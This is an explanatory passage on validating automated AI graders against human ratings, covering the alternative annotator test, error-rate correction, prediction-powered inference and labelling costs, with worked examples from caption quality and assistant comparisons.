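The evaluator should first state which decision the score will inform. A regulator who penalises broadcasters for single bad programmes needs item-level agreement with viewers, but a developer choosing between two assistants needs only system-level agreement.

The decision also determines who should do the rating. For captions, the raters should usually be DHH viewers, and the study should record which of them use sound, because hard of hearing viewers mind delay more than deaf viewers do. For medical advice, physicians can judge whether an answer is correct and patients can say whether they understood it, but averaging their ratings would not properly measure either correctness or understanding.

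The items should be a random sample covering the full range of quality, since a narrow range weakens the correlation. If serious failures are rare, the evaluator can include extra ones and give them less weight in the analysis. Picking items by their scores on the metric would distort the result, as it did in the 2017 test of ACE.

The number of ratings each clip needs depends on the purpose. If a study collects 600 ratings, each as noisy as those in the 2024 caption study, spreading them over 600 clips instead of 75 would roughly halve the variance of a captioning method's average rating. But with only one rating per clip, the study cannot measure how far viewers agree. To test a metric on individual clips, the evaluator needs several ratings per clip and should report human agreement beside the metric's result.

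Testing each source separately requires more items, because each source needs enough for its own estimate. With 50 items, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.75.

The human labels need checking too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a grader called JEV with GPT-6 on 240 answers. With the original labels, JEV was slightly more accurate (87.5% against 86.7%). After people reviewed disputed items and changed 28 labels, GPT-6 was ahead (98.3% against 95.8%). This shows how easily label errors can decide a close comparison, though the new figures are not a fair measure of either grader because the reviewers checked only selected items.

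### Could a grader replace one of the raters?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with human raters into a yes-or-no test. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the grader labels the same items. The evaluator then follows these steps:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, measure how closely that person matches the remaining people, and how closely the grader does. With categories, this is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label.
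3. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the grader was at least as close as the person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person was at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε.
5. Repeat this for every person and adjust for the number of tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

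The allowance ε reflects the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose three experts label 100 answers. Against the first expert, the grader is closer on 18 answers, the expert is closer on 22, and they tie on 60, so ρ_f is 0.78 and ρ_h is 0.82. The grader beats this expert with ε at 0.2 (p ≈ 0.007) but not with ε at 0.1 (p ≈ 0.17). A grader can therefore pass even if it matches the group slightly less well than the experts do. Passing means only that the grader is unlikely to be much worse, and the evaluator has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

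Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one set of instructions. No model passed on the tenth, a set of comparisons from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier seemed to agree with people as well as people agreed with one another. Results also varied within datasets. When models assessed emotional support for young queer people, all of them passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other nine qualities none did.

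The test needs the same people to label every item, which rules out many studies. Thompson and colleagues' 216 viewers, for example, each rated only some of the 280 caption versions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its software repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It calculates the agreement among the three labels, then replaces one of them with the grader's and recalculates. By default, the grader passes if there is good statistical evidence that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement must fall by less than 0.06.

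With standard instructions, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The number rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five ways of prompting, though choosing the best result afterwards overstates the models' performance. About 100 items were often enough. In one set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 graders that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate graders did.

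Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when people hardly agree. Caption ratings may fall below this limit, since a single rating in the 2024 study had an estimated reliability of 0.13. Correlating the metric with ratings averaged over many viewers is then more informative. Correlation also works for WER, which is a percentage and so cannot directly replace a rating from 1 to 7.

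Both tests can overlook a minority of raters. In the original version, a grader that always gave the majority's label would get a perfect score. If most raters of delayed captions were deaf, a metric that matched their ratings could pass even if it didn't match those of hard-of-hearing viewers. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group.

### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

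A grader that is good enough to replace a rater may still give a misleading pass rate. Suppose it marks answers as good or bad. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good answers, the expected pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term covers good answers that pass, and the second covers bad answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives

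θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where a positive test does not always mean the patient is ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated graders. People label a sample of answers, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate q₁ and q₀. The formula then converts the pass rate on a much larger set into an estimate of the true share.

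The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. If J is 0.14, a one-point error in the pass rate changes the corrected figure by about seven points.

#### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose a grader passes 70% of the answers from assistant A and 70% of those from assistant B. It passes 90% of good answers from both. It rejects 80% of A's bad answers but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. For 1,000 answers each, the results are:

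| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 714 | 600 |
| Good answers that pass | 643 | 540 |
| Bad answers | 286 | 400 |
| Bad answers that pass | 57 | 160 |
| Total passes | 700 | 700 |

The formula recovers the true shares. For A, θ = (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. For B, it is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. A is 11 points better than B, although their raw scores are equal.

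Now suppose the evaluator pools the human labels, using the same number of randomly chosen answers from each assistant. The pooled specificity is about 68%, and the corrected rate is 66% for both assistants. This is the right average for the two together, but pooling has removed the difference between them.

Pooling can also make a wrong ranking look more convincing. If B's pass rate were 72%, its true share of good answers would be 64%, still below A's 71%. The raw scores would put B ahead by 2 points, and the pooled correction would increase that lead to 3.4 points.

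Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. However, a small difference does not guarantee that the shared correction is reliable. On mathematics questions, the two values of J did not differ significantly, but the correction still produced a lead between two models that were almost equally accurate.

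Researchers already rely on shared error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated its sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) from 164 labelled pairs and applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two comments from people, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates held for such pairs, which they acknowledge they did not test.

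*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an evaluator cannot tell from a grader's comparisons alone, however many there are, whether an answer won because of its quality or its presentation. The evaluator also needs either some trusted labels or pairs of answers that present the same content in different styles.

### Combining many scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead of the grader's pass rate. People label a random sample of answers, the grader scores those and many more, and the extra scores adjust for luck in the sample. In its tuned form, the estimate is

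θ = Ȳ + λ(p_rest − p_labelled)

Here Ȳ is the share of labelled answers that people rated good, p_labelled is the grader's pass rate on the same answers, and p_rest is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. The weight λ depends on how well the grader's scores follow the human labels.

Suppose people label 200 of B's answers and rate 63% of them good, while the grader passes 73% of them. The grader passes only 70% of another 1,000 answers, so the labelled sample was probably a little better than usual. The best λ here is about 0.48, and applying it to the 3-point gap gives 63 − 0.48 × 3 = 61.6%, which is closer to the true 60%. If the grader were useless, λ would be about zero and the estimate would stay at about 63%.

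The method works on any scale, so caption researchers could use it with WER. Suppose viewers give 50 clips an average rating of 4.80, and those clips have an average WER of 24%. Another 450 clips from the same broadcaster have an average WER of 20%. In the 2024 study, ratings fell by about 0.035 for each percentage point of WER. With λ set to −0.035, the estimated rating for the broadcaster is 4.80 + 0.035 × 4 = 4.94. WER's bias towards ASR captions would not bias this estimate if viewers rate a random sample from each source.

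This table compares three ways of estimating A's 11-point lead over B, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other graded answers per assistant. The intervals are a calculation from the standard variance formulas:

| Method | 95% confidence interval for A's lead |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2 to 21 points |
| Error-rate correction, separate for each assistant | −3 to 26 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4 to 19 points |

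The error-rate correction does worse here than ignoring the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. With labels for 10% of the votes, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the error-rate correction and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned prediction-powered inference.

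The error-rate correction's one advantage is that it remains valid when the labelled answers are better or worse on average than the new ones, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference does not, because it treats the labelled answers as a random sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a method related to prediction-powered inference under these conditions and found a bias of up to 14 points, compared with less than one point for the error-rate correction. An evaluator who can label a random sample of each assistant's current answers should normally prefer prediction-powered inference.

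Live leaderboards may break this condition in another way, by using earlier votes to decide which assistants to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most existing methods assume sampling does not depend on earlier results, and proposes a method that allows for this dependence.

### How many labels, and at what cost?

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), when automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings they save is roughly the square of their correlation with those ratings. WER could therefore reduce the number of clips that viewers need to rate by about 48% for broadcast captions, where its 2026 correlation was −0.69, but only 15% for ASR captions, where it was −0.39.

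When an automatic score is used to compare two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their automatic scores and the difference in their human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares these differences text by text for machine translation systems that translate the same texts. In caption research, this would mean correlating the difference in WER between a clip's broadcast and ASR captions with the difference in their ratings.

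Testing both systems on the same texts also reduces the number of labels needed. In human-only evaluation, using different texts raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. But Gao and colleagues warn that when there are few labels, the usual significance test can produce false positives too often, and they offer a permutation test as a safer alternative.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The interval is this narrow partly because the corrected share of good answers is zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero. With the same grader and a pass rate of 70%, 200 labels would give an interval about 16 points wide.

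An 80% chance of detecting the 11-point difference between assistants A and B would require about 267 human-labeled answers from each. With prediction-powered inference and another 1,000 automatically graded answers per assistant, about 183 human-labeled answers from each would be enough. Detecting a difference one tenth as large would require roughly 100 times as many labels.

Using fewer trusted labels may not save much money. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, trusted labels cost about 16 times as much as the grader's scores. At that price, cutting the number of labels from 267 to 183 would lower the total cost by only about 4%, because the evaluator also has to pay for the extra grading. If expert labels cost 200 times as much as the grader's scores, the saving would be about 29%.

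Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. Developers of the strongest assistants therefore still need many human labels, though a grader can save more labels when it assesses models less accurate than itself.

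Small samples can still settle some practical questions. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a choice among three versions of a ranking system at Amazon. Experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and the combined estimate picked the version that later did best in a live trial, where daily sales rose by about 4%.

### When to test again

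A new assistant needs new human labels, because labels for another assistant's answers don't show how often the grader misses the new assistant's mistakes. The same grader can also be much less reliable when the assistant is compared with a different rival. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 74% when Claude was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 44% when it was compared with Qwen3-235B, although each figure comes from only about 50 labelled votes. Graders trained on older answers may also be less reliable on answers from newer models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether they still work on those answers.

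An evaluator can check a new grader, a new version of it or a change in its instructions without collecting new ratings, by running it on stored answers that people have already labelled, provided that those answers resemble current ones. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), stricter instructions stopped commercial graders from rewarding decorative citations, and the graders still recognised at least 93% of clear errors. The risk was that graders told to declare more ties might miss differences in harder cases, where both answers were correct but one gave better support. A test that contained only obvious errors would not have revealed this risk.

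An assistant trained on a grader's scores also needs new labels because of Goodhart's law, even if the grader has not changed. A broadcaster needs new viewer ratings of its captions if it moves from stenographers to ASR or adopts a substantially different recogniser. If only the text clean-up rules change, it just needs to recalculate WER for clips that viewers have already rated.
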